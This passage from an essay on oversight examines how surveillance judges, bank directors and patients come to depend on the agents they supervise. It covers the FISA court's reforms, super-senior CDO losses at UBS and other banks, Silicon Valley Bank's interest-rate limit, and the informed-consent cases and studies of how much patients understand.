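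When Walton wrote, the law gave the court no way to invite outsiders to argue against the government. A company that received an order could contest it, but he could name only one case in which the court had heard a substantive challenge to a government directive, involving Yahoo in 2007 and 2008. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the phone-records programme had no valid legal basis, as the law firm Hunton (2014) reported. Judges had renewed the programme for more than seven years with no opponent to make that argument.

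The USA FREEDOM Act, which Congress passed in June 2015, ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records that November. The phone companies kept the records, and the government had to ask the court for an order to obtain those connected to a specific number or other identifier.

| Period | Who approved the starting numbers |
|---|---|
| May 2006 to March 2009 | NSA officials, although automated tools also used unapproved numbers |
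| March to September 2009 | The court, except in emergencies |
| September 2009 to early 2014 | NSA officials |
| From early 2014, at President Obama's request, and under the 2015 Act | The court, except in emergencies |

Congress had made a version of Walton's temporary remedy permanent. It also required the court to name at least five people with expertise in fields such as privacy or communications technology who could advise it as outside advocates. The court must appoint one when a case raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. It may also appoint a technical adviser for any case. The Act requires the executive branch to review the court's significant opinions and publish as much of them as it can.

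In 2006 an outside advocate could have argued that the law did not permit bulk collection at all. She would have been less likely to discover the alert list, because she would have read the same false report as the judges. A technical adviser might have asked to see how the list worked, but the court decides whether it needs technical help, and the 2006 report gave the judges little reason to seek it.

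The new system also went wrong, because phone companies sent the NSA some call records that it had no authority to receive. The agency's own analysts noticed the irregularities, and in June 2018 the NSA announced that it was therefore deleting all the call records it had collected under the 2015 Act.

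## Approving limits on reported numbers: bank boards before 2008

A large bank's directors control its traders much as the surveillance court controlled the NSA's analysts. They set limits in advance and rely on the bank's own staff to report breaches. Before 2008 this arrangement failed at several of the world's largest banks, even though the staff who produced the risk figures mostly believed them. The directors had approved limits on risk measures, but those measures were close to zero for the securities that later lost their banks the most money.

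### From home loans to super-senior tranches

A mortgage-backed security is a bond that pays investors from the repayments on thousands of home loans. Banks divide the claims on each pool of loans into layers called tranches. When borrowers default, the lowest tranche bears the losses until nothing is left of it, and then the next one up does. Rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely they are to repay, gave the top tranches their best grade, AAA, and lower ones grades such as BBB. Many of the loans were subprime, meaning the borrowers had weak credit records.

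Banks found the BBB tranches hard to sell, so they packed them into another security, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO). A CDO bought BBB tranches from many mortgage pools and issued its own tranches, most of them rated AAA. *The CDO Machine*, part of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) report, explains that the rating agencies agreed to this because they believed that if one bond in a CDO went bad, a second was very unlikely to go bad at the same time. Bankers called the last tranche to bear losses "super-senior" and treated it as safer than AAA.

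The high ratings depended on that belief. Suppose a CDO holds 100 bonds, each with a 10% chance of becoming worthless. If they fail independently, the chance that more than 40 fail is less than one in a trillion. If they all fail together, that chance is 10%. A few investors saw the weakness at the time. In the FCIC's *The Madness*, Sihan Shu of Paulson & Co., a hedge fund that bet against the mortgage market, points out that each mortgage security already held loans from the same few states. Combining many of these securities left the geographic mix unchanged.

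The BBB tranches were also thin. Suppose each bond in a CDO bears the mortgage losses between 4% and 7% of its pool. Lower tranches absorb the first 4%, and at 7% the bond is worthless. If mortgage losses reach *m* per cent, the bond loses a fraction (*m* − 4)/3 of its value. If all the pools behave alike, the CDO loses the same fraction. Now let the CDO's lower tranches absorb the first 40% of its value, which leaves 60% for the super-senior tranche. Once *m* passes 5.2, that tranche loses the fraction

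((*m* − 4)/3 − 0.4) / 0.6

| Mortgage losses in every pool | Loss on the CDO | Loss on the super-senior tranche |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 33% | 0% |
| 5.2% | 40% | 0% |
| 5.5% | 50% | 17% |
| 6% | 67% | 44% |
| 7% | 100% | 100% |

The super-senior tranche loses nothing until mortgage losses reach 5.2%, and it loses everything once they reach 7%. Its price would start falling earlier, as soon as investors expected such losses. But the price record from years when nobody expected them would be steady.

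### What the risk figures left out

Bank directors approve a risk appetite, a statement of how much risk the bank is willing to take. They also approve limits on particular measures of risk, and managers divide these limits among the trading desks.

The most common measure was value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $100 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. The figure does not indicate how much more. In the simplest version, which assumes that price changes follow a bell curve,

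VaR = 2.33 · *σ* · *V*

Here *V* is the value of the portfolio and *σ* is the standard deviation of its daily price changes, which staff estimate from past prices.

Suppose a bank holds $50 billion of super-senior tranches and the price history gives a *σ* of 0.02%. Its VaR is $23 million. Over a year of 250 trading days, the same method gives about $370 million. But if mortgage losses reach 6%, as in the table, the bank loses $22 billion.

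Super-senior tranches had little price history of their own, so some banks used that of another security. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), a comparison of 11 large firms by regulators from five countries, found that firms with bigger problems tended to use AAA corporate bonds. These were a poor match because a highly rated company's bond depends mostly on that company's own fortunes, while a CDO is more sensitive to shocks that hit all borrowers at once. A super-senior tranche also becomes more sensitive to defaults as the tranches below it lose value.

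More recent data alone would not have fixed this. When firms recalculated their VaR with prices from the crisis, most figures rose by 30% to 80%, and the largest rises were at least 200%. A 200% rise would take the $23 million in the example to only about $70 million. Still, a sudden rise could have prompted somebody to ask questions.

Most of the 11 firms maintained that VaR had generally worked as expected, and some added that a measure built on past prices could never capture a shock worse than any in the record. Their defence is fair in that VaR describes losses on ordinary bad days, but this also means that a board's limit on VaR does not cap how much the bank can lose.

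Limits based on ratings had a similar gap. A bank might allow itself only $1 billion of BBB mortgage bonds but set no limit on AAA securities. It could then hold any amount of a super-senior tranche whose payments came entirely from BBB mortgage bonds.

### UBS

By mid-2008 the Swiss bank UBS had written down $42.8 billion in the crisis, according to *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's public summary of its investigation. Super-senior tranches accounted for $21.7 billion of this. UBS had held about $50 billion of them, so it lost roughly 43% of their face value.

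UBS's board had set the investment bank very ambitious targets for profit and for catching up with competitors. The board and top management also kept what the regulator called a conservative risk appetite, and UBS repeatedly turned down the investment bank's requests for higher risk limits and for certain loans to heavily indebted companies. These refusals applied to risks that UBS's measures could detect, so they were weaker evidence of firm control than an observer might have assumed.

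The desk that created CDOs kept their super-senior tranches, which paid too little interest to attract many outside buyers. The desk could borrow cheaply through the rest of the bank and earn a small margin, so the trade was worth doing only on a huge scale. At a hypothetical margin of 0.2% a year, $50 billion would earn $100 million, and the $21.7 billion that UBS lost would equal 217 years of that income.

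UBS bought protection on part of these holdings, often against only the first 2% to 4% of losses, and then treated them as fully hedged. Euromoney's *There's only one lesson to learn from UBS* traces the 2% figure to five years of stable prices. On a $50 billion holding, 2% protection would cover the first $1 billion of losses. UBS counted the positions as "VaR neutral", and they dropped out of key internal risk reports. Staff subtracted the hedges before giving senior managers the totals. Most business lines had no limit on the face value of their holdings.

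Others at UBS came close to finding the problem. After an internal hedge fund, Dillon Read Capital Management, lost money on mortgages, the bank's auditors mentioned to a risk committee that losses could suddenly erode AAA tranches of CDOs. The committee ordered an analysis of whether the investment bank had similar risks, but the results arrived only after the crisis had begun. In March 2007 the committee also declined, for the time being, to set hard limits on the size of the balance sheet. The approval process for the hedges began only after UBS had acquired the super-senior tranches, so approval was nearly a foregone conclusion. Aghion and Tirole describe company directors who had the same difficulty with documents that were finished before they saw them.

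UBS did not learn the extent of its exposure until the beginning of August 2007, so managers could not have given the directors a total before then. The regulator kept its full report confidential, and the summary does not set out which papers the directors saw.

Without knowing any mathematics, UBS's directors could have asked for the face value of everything the bank owned that depended on American mortgages, before subtracting any hedges. As of August 2007 the total was 173.8 billion Swiss francs, against 66.1 billion of positions that would gain if the market fell. The directors could also have asked which stress tests the staff had rejected. These tests estimate the bank's losses in an imagined crisis, and UBS had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic.

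UBS explained its write-downs in a 50-page report to shareholders in April 2008. Lanka Business Online reported that the bank conceded its risk controllers had not challenged the CDO desk enough. According to Swissinfo, UBS also criticised its own practice of paying bonuses on revenue without formally considering how lasting or sound that revenue was. Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs* notes that the bank's general counsel and internal auditors prepared the underlying investigation with help from outside firms.

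The Swiss Federal Banking Commission made its own inquiries and confirmed UBS's account of its failure. It found no evidence that managers had deliberately harmed the bank or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. The commission had missed the risks too, so it had an interest in calling the crisis hard to foresee. But UBS was still adding to its super-senior holdings in the second quarter of 2007, which suggests that its staff thought them safe.

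UBS's shareholders had little success holding the board to account. Ethos, a Swiss shareholder group, requested a special audit in December 2007 and then asked the board whether risk control had been independent of the managers taking the risks (Ethos, 2008). The chairman, Marcel Ospel, stepped down in April 2008, when the write-downs had reached $37.4 billion (Associated Press, *UBS will write down $19 billion*, 2008). UBS later decided to take no legal action against its former directors and officers (The D&O Diary, *UBS will take no action against former company officials and other*, 2010).

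### Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and AIG

Citigroup had about $43 billion of super-senior exposure in 2007. It had kept around $18 billion of the tranches outright and sold another $25 billion to vehicles that funded the purchase with commercial paper, loans that investors renew every few weeks or months. To reassure those investors, Citigroup had promised to buy the paper if nobody else would, an arrangement bankers called a liquidity put. When investors stopped renewing in the summer of 2007, Citigroup had to buy back all $25 billion.

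Charles Prince, the chairman and chief executive, and Robert Rubin, who chaired the board's executive committee, told the congressional inquiry that they had not known of either holding before September 2007. Rubin had been co-head of Goldman Sachs and US treasury secretary, so a lack of financial training is an unlikely explanation for his ignorance. In mid-October Citigroup told investors that it had about $13 billion of subprime exposure. A manager's warning about defective mortgages did not reach Rubin until 3 November. The next day Citigroup raised the figure to $55 billion, and Prince resigned.

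In February 2008 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks in the United States, criticised Citigroup's board for its oversight. The criticism was justified, but regulators had not done much better. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that supervisors had recognised years earlier that collateralised debt obligations could concentrate risk, but had concluded that Wall Street knew what it was doing.

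The directors could have asked which of the assets Citigroup had sold it might have to take back, under what conditions, and how much at once. Someone could have answered by reading the contracts, without a model of the mortgage market.

Asking about the size of Citigroup's holdings might not have been enough. Prince told the inquiry that if somebody had said Citigroup held $40 billion of risk-free AAA paper on a $2 trillion balance sheet, it would not have caught his attention. If other directors thought as he did, the total would have reassured them unless they also asked how the paper could lose money.

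A ceiling on face value limits losses even if everyone in the bank is wrong about the risk. If UBS had limited its super-senior holdings to $10 billion and lost the same 43%, it would have lost $4.3 billion on them instead of $21.7 billion. A ceiling also restricts assets that really are safe, but with super-senior tranches the bank would have given up only a thin margin.

Merrill Lynch, the investment bank that arranged the most CDOs, kept more of them in-house as outside demand weakened. It also kept more of the risk after AIG, an insurer that had been covering other firms' super-senior risks, began to slow that business in 2006. Merrill's chief executive, Stan O'Neal, told the inquiry that he was startled to learn this because he had assumed the firm created CDOs only when customers wanted them. On 5 October 2007, Merrill estimated its losses on CDOs and subprime mortgages at $4.5 billion.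 Executives gave the board a detailed account of the problem on 21 October, and three days later Merrill reported a write-down of $7.9 billion.

Merrill's directors could have asked every quarter what share of its new CDOs the firm had failed to sell. A rising share would have been a sign that the business was no longer what they had approved. It would also have prompted them to ask why Merrill was willing to hold CDOs that other investors would not buy at the same price.

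AIG sold protection to other firms through credit default swaps, contracts in which it promised to compensate them for losses on nearly $80 billion of super-senior tranches. Gary Gorton, a finance professor, had designed the model AIG used to analyse these positions, and it dealt mainly with whether the tranches would default. But many of the contracts also required AIG to hand over cash as security if the tranches fell in market value or if AIG lost its high credit rating.

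Senior AIG executives told the inquiry they had not known about these terms until the demands for cash began in July 2007. In August the head of the unit that sold the swaps told investors he could not see a realistic way to lose a dollar on them. By September 2008 AIG could no longer meet the demands, and the Federal Reserve rescued it with an $85 billion loan. The board's most useful question would have been when AIG might have to pay cash even if no tranche had defaulted. A lawyer could have answered it by reading the contracts, however good the default model was.

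### Firms that acted earlier

The Senior Supervisors Group compared firms' practices by sending them a questionnaire and interviewing their senior managers in November 2007. It did not name the firms.

| | Firms that coped better | Firms with more serious problems |
|---|---|---|
| Credit quality | Made their own assessments of the underlying assets | Relied on agency ratings |
| Prices | Sometimes sold a small part of a holding to see what it fetched | Kept valuing super-senior tranches at or near face value |
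| Size of holdings | Sometimes checked totals before hedges as well as after | Some lost sight of the total |
| Timing | Some identified major risks by mid-2006 | Some did not discuss them at the top until 2007 |

Managers at some of the better firms asked their consumer-lending staff how many borrowers were defaulting, then used the answers to scale back the CDO business. Elsewhere, managers of business lines kept such information to themselves, or layers of management delayed and distorted it on the way up. A few firms avoided parts of the CDO business altogether.

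The comparison covers only 11 firms. The regulators interviewed managers after the outcome was known, so executives at a lucky firm may have credited their own good judgement. The regulators also studied managers much more than directors. The findings are more convincing where the mechanism is clear. For instance, selling part of a holding produces a price that does not depend on the bank's model, although the regulators cautioned that one sale may not reliably indicate the value of the rest.

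Goldman Sachs reacted to an even simpler signal in December 2006, when its mortgage business lost money ten days in a row. The losses were small, but the chief financial officer, David Viniar, called a meeting of traders and risk managers on 14 December to review the positions. They decided to reduce the firm's exposure to the mortgage market.

Ten losing days in a row are weak evidence of trouble. A trading desk that is equally likely to gain or lose each day has about an 11% chance of such a run in a year of 250 trading days, so a firm with ten such desks would have roughly one false alarm a year. Goldman still did well to investigate before it had proof, because a false alarm would only take up a meeting, while missing a real problem could cost billions.

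The warning from daily losses also depended on accurate prices. A desk that records its holdings at face value every evening shows no losses on them while the market falls, so its managers never see ten losing days. Directors who want to rely on this warning therefore need to ask where the prices come from.

Goldman's managers protected the firm, as its shareholders wanted, but some of its customers took the other side of the bets. In 2010 Goldman settled a case with the US Securities and Exchange Commission over a CDO called Abacus. The firm acknowledged that its marketing materials should have disclosed that a hedge fund betting against the CDO had helped choose its contents.

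It is doubtful that boards with more financial experts would have reacted as Goldman did. FinanceAsia reported that UBS listed only one financial expert on its board, but studies of the crisis have not generally found that boards with more experts did better, possibly because shareholders stood to gain from risk.

### A limit that Silicon Valley Bank did not keep

According to the New York Fed, the same group of regulators, by then from seven countries, reported in October 2009 that banks still had substantial work to do on governance, pay incentives, computer systems and internal controls. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, held much simpler assets than CDOs when it failed in March 2023.

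The bank had put a large part of its customers' deposits into long-term bonds, mostly government-backed. Such bonds lose value when interest rates rise, and the bank had a limit on how much of its economic value it could lose from a rise. This limit covered the right danger. In a review published in April 2023, the Federal Reserve found that the bank's own figures had breached it on and off since 2017.

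In April 2022 the bank changed an assumption in its model about how long depositors would leave their money. The change reduced the reported risk, although the bank still held the same bonds. In a simplified example, a bank has $100 of bonds that lose 6% of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rise. If rates rise by 2 points, the bonds lose $12. Deposits that stay at low interest become more valuable to the bank when rates rise. If staff assume depositors will stay for about a year, this benefit is worth roughly $2 and the bank's net loss is $10. If they assume four years, the benefit is roughly $8 and the net loss falls to $4.

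On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that the board had not received adequate information from managers and had not held them accountable. The review also blamed the Fed's own supervisors, which makes its criticism of the bank easier to trust.

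The directors could have required managers to report the figure under both the old and new assumptions about depositors whenever a change of model brought the bank back within a limit. They would then have seen that the bank had met its limit without reducing its risk, even if they did not know which assumption was right.

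## Informed consent and what patients actually understand

A patient who agrees to an operation depends on her surgeon much as a bank's directors depend on their managers. The surgeon recommends the operation, describes its risks and often performs it. But the patient has a stronger veto than most principals, because a doctor may not normally treat a competent adult without her consent. This veto gives her real control only if she knows enough to refuse a treatment that would not serve her.

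Informed consent is meant to give her that knowledge. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) divides consent into five elements, which other writers name slightly differently.

| Element | What it requires | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The patient can take in information and weigh it | She is unconscious or badly confused |
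| Disclosure | The doctor explains the treatment, its risks and the alternatives | He leaves out a risk that would have changed her mind |
| Comprehension | She understands the explanation and how it applies to her | She hears that a drug might help and thinks it will cure her |
| Voluntariness | Nobody forces or pressures her | She fears that her doctor will resent a refusal |
| Authorisation | She decides and gives permission | Someone signs the form after the operation |

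A signature is evidence of authorisation and of little else.

### From doctors' custom to the patient's decision

American courts had long treated surgery without permission as battery, but they paid less attention to what the patient knew before agreeing. Lawyers usually trace the phrase "informed consent" to *Salgo v. Leland Stanford Jr. University Board of Trustees* (1957). Martin Salgo had lost the use of his legs after a test in which doctors injected dye into his aorta. A California appeal court said that doctors must disclose the facts a patient needs for intelligent consent, but allowed them some discretion in discussing risks. By 1967 courts in 22 American jurisdictions recognised a duty to disclose, and most measured it by what doctors customarily told patients.

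In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit rejected that measure. Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI typist, had a spinal operation for back pain in 1959. The next day he fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. His surgeon, William Spence, later testified that about 1% of these operations could lead to paralysis even without a fall. He had not mentioned this risk because he thought doing so might deter patients from surgery they needed. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. She signed a consent form after the operation.

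The judges doubted that doctors had any settled custom about warnings, and feared that a doctor who testified about one might only be giving his own opinion. More importantly, a standard based on custom would let the medical profession decide how much patients were entitled to know. The court held instead that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant when deciding. Even a very small chance of death or serious disability could meet this test. A doctor could stay silent in an emergency, or if disclosure itself threatened the patient's health, but not merely because the patient might refuse treatment. The court ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether Spence should have given a warning.

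Britain took longer to make this change. Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts what he did as proper. In *Sidaway* (1985), the House of Lords judges disagreed about whether this test should also cover warnings. Lord Diplock thought it should, because mentioning risks would only put patients off treatment that experts thought good for them. He accepted that an educated man such as a judge would want to know the risks, but said that such a man could ask. Lord Scarman favoured a rule like *Canterbury*'s. Lord Bridge thought medical opinion should usually settle the matter, but that doctors had to answer specific questions truthfully and disclose some obviously important dangers, such as a 10% risk of a stroke.

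The UK Supreme Court case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) showed the weakness of waiting for patients to ask. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers tend to have larger babies, and in 9–10% of their vaginal births the baby's shoulders get stuck. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not normally mention this because it rarely led to serious injury. She said that if she did, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she thought was not in mothers' interests. Montgomery's son was stuck for 12 minutes without enough oxygen, and he has cerebral palsy.

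Montgomery had told McLellan more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The Scottish courts ruled that this did not oblige McLellan to explain the danger, since Montgomery had not asked about specific risks. Montgomery had a degree in molecular biology, and her mother and sister were both doctors. The Supreme Court called the rule a reversal of logic, because the patients who know least are the ones who most need information and are least able to ask for it. Senator DeWine had similarly complained that intelligence officials gave information only when asked the right questions.

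The court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risks in a recommended treatment, and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. The judges took the second part of this test from an Australian case about a woman who was already blind in one eye. An operation that might blind the other eye was more serious for her than for most people.

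The ruling separates two questions that *Bolam* had treated as one. Doctors know best how likely an injury is, but they have no special expertise in whether a particular woman should accept that risk to avoid a caesarean.

McLellan's testimony is also unusually good evidence that disclosure can change what happens. An expert witness for the health board agreed with her that most women would choose a caesarean if their doctors warned them of the risk. Montgomery had the formal authority to choose, since McLellan would have performed a caesarean if asked, but by not warning her, McLellan in effect made the decision herself.

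### Who draws up the list of options

The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) limited the *Montgomery* duty by letting medical opinion decide which alternatives are reasonable. Mr McCulloch, aged 39, went into hospital with chest pain in 2012. His cardiologist did not offer him anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of inflammation around the heart. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home. His family argued that she should at least have told him about the drugs. Some doctors would have prescribed them, but a responsible body of medical opinion supported her decision not to.

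To explain its ruling, the court imagined a condition with ten possible treatments. If the doctor thinks only four are reasonable, and a responsible body of doctors would support her in rejecting the other six, she need not mention those six. She must explain the advantages, disadvantages and material risks of all four, not only of the one she recommends. The judges reasoned that a wider duty would overload patients with information and could force doctors to present treatments they thought inappropriate.

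Tan's *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments* describes *Montgomery* as a departure from the professional test for advice. After *McCulloch*, that test again governs part of the advice. A patient chooses from the treatments her doctor lists, and the profession sets the standard for what the doctor may leave out. This matters little to her if nearly every doctor would advise against the omitted treatment, but it matters more when doctors disagree, as they did about McCulloch's care, because her own doctor need not tell her that others would have offered something else.

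### What a court can check

Courts mostly examine what the doctor said, because it is much harder to establish years later what the patient understood. The D.C. Circuit said in a footnote that a doctor who makes a reasonable effort to explain has done his duty, even if the patient does not fully grasp the explanation. The judges were optimistic that almost any patient could at least roughly follow a plain account of the options and risks.

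Doctors must do more under *Montgomery*. The UK Supreme Court said that the information must be comprehensible, and that a doctor does not meet the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely demanding a signature. But the duty is to take reasonable care, so doctors do not have to test whether the patient understood, and a patient who misunderstood a clear explanation would have difficulty winning a claim.

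Lawsuits also reveal only a small share of the failures to disclose. Suppose surgeons perform Canterbury's operation on 100 people without mentioning the 1% risk of paralysis. All 100 have consented without knowing a fact that might have mattered to them, but about 99 will not be paralyzed and will have no claim over the omission. Under the American ruling, a patient who is paralyzed must also show that a prudent person would have refused the operation. The judges chose this test because hindsight can too easily distort an injured patient's account of what he would have done. The British court asked what Montgomery herself would probably have decided, and could rely on McLellan's evidence to answer that.

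Researchers can learn more about comprehension than courts can, since they can question patients soon after they consent, whether or not anything goes wrong.

### How the test changes the score

Researchers can measure comprehension in several ways. In a recall test, patients name a risk in their own words. In a recognition test, they pick the right statement from a list or mark statements true or false. For an applied question, they have to use what they know, for instance by saying what they would do if they developed a fever at home.

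Recognition tests usually produce higher scores, partly because people can guess. Suppose that 40% of the people in a drug trial know that chance decided which treatment they received, and the other 60% have no idea.

| How the researcher asks | What people who don't know do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Give a wrong answer or none | 40% |
| Four choices, one correct | Guess at random | 55% |
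| True or false | Guess at random | 70% |
| True, false or unsure, with half marks for unsure | Choose "unsure" | 70% |

Open questions can also understate what people understand, because some who would recognise the right answer cannot put it into words. Actual understanding probably lies between the two kinds of score. Tam and colleagues found that studies with open questions reported lower understanding of a trial's purpose, its voluntary nature and the freedom to withdraw. People in those studies were also less likely to be able to name a risk.

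The Quality of Informed Consent (QuIC), a widely used questionnaire, gives half marks when a respondent is unsure. For *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants’ experiences*, Atal, Dunne and colleagues (2018) gave a version of it to 15 pregnant women in Ireland who had joined a trial of the drug metformin for diabetes in pregnancy. The women scored 72 out of 100 on average. If every question counted equally, that score could mean they got 72% right and the rest wrong, or got only about 45% right and were unsure of the rest.

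The same women rated their own understanding at 92 on average. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) describes a study of 105 people in Argentine rheumatology trials that found an even larger gap. Just over half rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored high when the researchers tested them. Asking a patient whether she has understood is therefore a poor check, although it is probably the one doctors use most.

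Researchers also have no agreed standard for what score is good enough. Kashur, Ezekowitz and colleagues (2023), in *Patients acceptance and comprehension to written and verbal consent (PAC–VC)*, tested 18 people who had joined trials during treatment for a heart attack. Twelve had heard a short script in an ambulance, and six had received written information. The researchers counted 71% or more as adequate understanding, a threshold they admitted was arbitrary. They concluded that patients who heard the script understood most elements adequately. Yet that group averaged 61% and reached the threshold on only 6 of 17 topics. The group with written information averaged 65%. The sample is too small to compare speech with writing, but the study shows how much a finding of "adequate" understanding depends on the researcher.

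### What people in clinical trials understand

Most of the evidence comes from medical research, where comprehension is tested more often than in ordinary care. Tam and colleagues combined 103 studies published up to October 2013, covering 135 groups of participants or their parents, with 8 to 1,789 people in each group.

| What participants understood or could do | Pooled share | 95% confidence interval |
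|---|---|---|
| That they could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 71–80% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 64–75% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57–75% |
| Name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43–65% |
| What a placebo (dummy treatment) is | 53.3% | 38–68% |
| Randomisation (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% | 41–63% |

About a quarter of participants did not know that they could leave the study, and nearly half did not understand that their treatment would be assigned at random. Fewer participants could name a risk than understood the risks, perhaps again because recall is harder than recognition. However, the intervals around these two figures overlap, and the figures come from different sets of studies.

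Participants' understanding of trials did not detectably improve over 30 years, even though researchers kept trying to explain them better. Tam and colleagues suggest that trials may have become more complicated, that the efforts to explain them may have been too weak, or that people may already understand as much as they are going to. They also concede that their analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect an improvement.

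Individual studies differ far more than the pooled figures suggest. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed 14 studies whose questionnaires they could inspect. The share of people who understood randomisation ranged from 10% in the Argentine rheumatology trials to 96% in one group of Americans considering an HIV vaccine trial, who took the test before they signed. In one malaria vaccine study in Mali, 7% of participants answered correctly about side effects. In another, in Mali and the United States, 48% to 85% did, depending on the group. The second study's questionnaire was originally a teaching aid, so its participants may have had an easier test or better preparation.

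Pietrzykowski and Smilowska conclude that only a small minority of participants clearly understood every part of what they had agreed to. This is their summary of very different studies and not a figure they calculated. Tam and colleagues' averages make it plausible. No more than 52% of people can have understood everything if only 52% understood randomisation. If understanding one topic had no bearing on understanding another, the share who understood withdrawal, risks, placebos and randomisation would be

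0.758 × 0.670 × 0.533 × 0.521 ≈ 14%

People who understand one topic are more likely to understand the others, so the real share is probably between 14% and 52%.

Some participants also did not feel free to refuse. In the Malian study with the low score on side effects, 85% of urban participants understood that taking part was voluntary, but only 21% of rural participants did. Tam and colleagues found lower understanding of this point in low-income countries generally. They suggest that people there may not dare to refuse or withdraw because they fear their doctor's disapproval. If so, some participants who gave "wrong" answers may have been describing their situation accurately, and a clearer consent form would not help them much.

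### The therapeutic misconception

A person can know she is in a study and still misunderstand what the doctors are trying to do. Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz named this error in *The Therapeutic Misconception* (1982), after interviewing patients in psychiatric research. Some believed the researchers would choose whichever treatment suited each patient best.

Doctors in ordinary care are supposed to choose a drug to suit each patient, adjust the dose and switch drugs if the first one fails. In a randomised trial, chance assigns the drug and a written protocol may fix the dose. Often neither the patient nor her doctor knows which treatment she is getting. These rules let researchers compare treatments fairly. The trial may still be a good choice for her, but it is designed to serve future patients as well, sometimes to her disadvantage.

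The therapeutic misconception is an especially damaging kind of ignorance. A patient can rely on a doctor whose methods she doesn't understand if she knows he is working for her benefit. A patient with the misconception is wrong about what the doctor is trying to achieve, so she has no sound basis for relying on him.

Tam and colleagues defined therapeutic misconception as being unaware that the treatment might not succeed. They found that 62.4% of participants did not have it, which implies that nearly 38% did. This differs from the mistake Appelbaum described, since a patient can know that a drug may fail and still believe her doctor picked it for her. The misconception was more common in phase I trials, which test whether a drug is safe and at what dose. People in these trials were more likely than others to know about the risks and their freedom to withdraw, so they had not simply failed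 to listen.

Smaller studies also found that participants understood some aspects of the research but not others. In an American cancer study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe, all 50 participants knew they were taking part in research and recognised its purpose, but only 20% understood that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried additional risks. The pregnant women whom Atal and colleagues tested did well on questions about randomisation but poorly on whether their treatment was standard care.

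### Patients having ordinary treatment

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska argue that patients in ordinary care probably understand no more than people in trials, because trial staff are likely to explain things more thoroughly. The argument is reasonable for risks and alternatives, but most patients in ordinary care don't need to understand randomisation or placebos. Studies of ordinary treatment are better evidence, though they tend to cover fewer topics.

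*Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Jane Weeks and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 1,193 Americans who had received chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had spread to other parts of the body. Chemotherapy could ease these patients' symptoms and add weeks or months to their lives, but it could not cure them. When asked how likely a cure was, 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer gave an answer other than "not at all likely".

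The percentages include people who thought a cure was only "a little likely", so they do not mean that most patients expected to recover. The study also did not record what the doctors said, so it is unclear whether they failed to explain or the patients failed to take it in. Patients who rated their doctor's communication very highly were more likely to give an inaccurate answer. Patients may prefer doctors who sound hopeful, or hopeful patients may give everyone better ratings. Either way, a hospital that judged its consent process by patient satisfaction could reward doctors whose patients understood less.

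Michael Rothberg and colleagues (2010) studied what patients understood about a procedure that opens a narrowed artery, usually with a small mesh tube called a stent. In people with stable heart disease, the procedure can relieve chest pain, but the trials available at the time had not found that it prevented heart attacks. The researchers surveyed 153 patients at a Massachusetts hospital who had agreed to have their arteries examined and to undergo the procedure if their doctors thought it necessary. Of these patients, 88% believed that it would reduce their risk of a heart attack. By contrast, when the researchers described hypothetical patients to 27 cardiologists, 63% of the cardiologists thought the benefit was limited to relieving symptoms.

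The study covered a single hospital, and some patients may have come across the procedure as emergency treatment for a heart attack, when it does save lives. Even so, most patients were mistaken about the main reason to have it. This mistake could affect their decisions, since a patient with mild chest pain might well refuse a stent if she knew that it would only relieve the pain.

The evidence on consent to surgery is older and harder to separate from evidence on consent to research. A 2009 review by Matthew Falagas and colleagues covered both surgical patients and trial participants. According to Tam and colleagues, it found that only around half understood all the components of consent.

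### When a wrong answer does not mean a bad decision

Patients who scored low may still have had control. A patient might understand everything when she decides and forget it a month later. Her consent would then be sound, and the test would have measured her memory. Some studies in Tam and colleagues' analysis tested people years after they had consented. Later testing was associated with lower scores for naming a risk and understanding confidentiality, but not with significantly different scores on the other topics, including randomisation, placebos and the freedom to withdraw.

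In two of the studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, people had less chance to forget what they had been told. In South Africa, researchers questioned 192 parents within an hour of the consent discussion, and only 65% knew that taking part was voluntary. An Italian study let people consult the consent form while they answered. Correct answers about benefits still varied from about 35% to 97%, depending on whether people found the relevant passage. Forgetting therefore explains some of the low scores, but many people had not understood in the first place.

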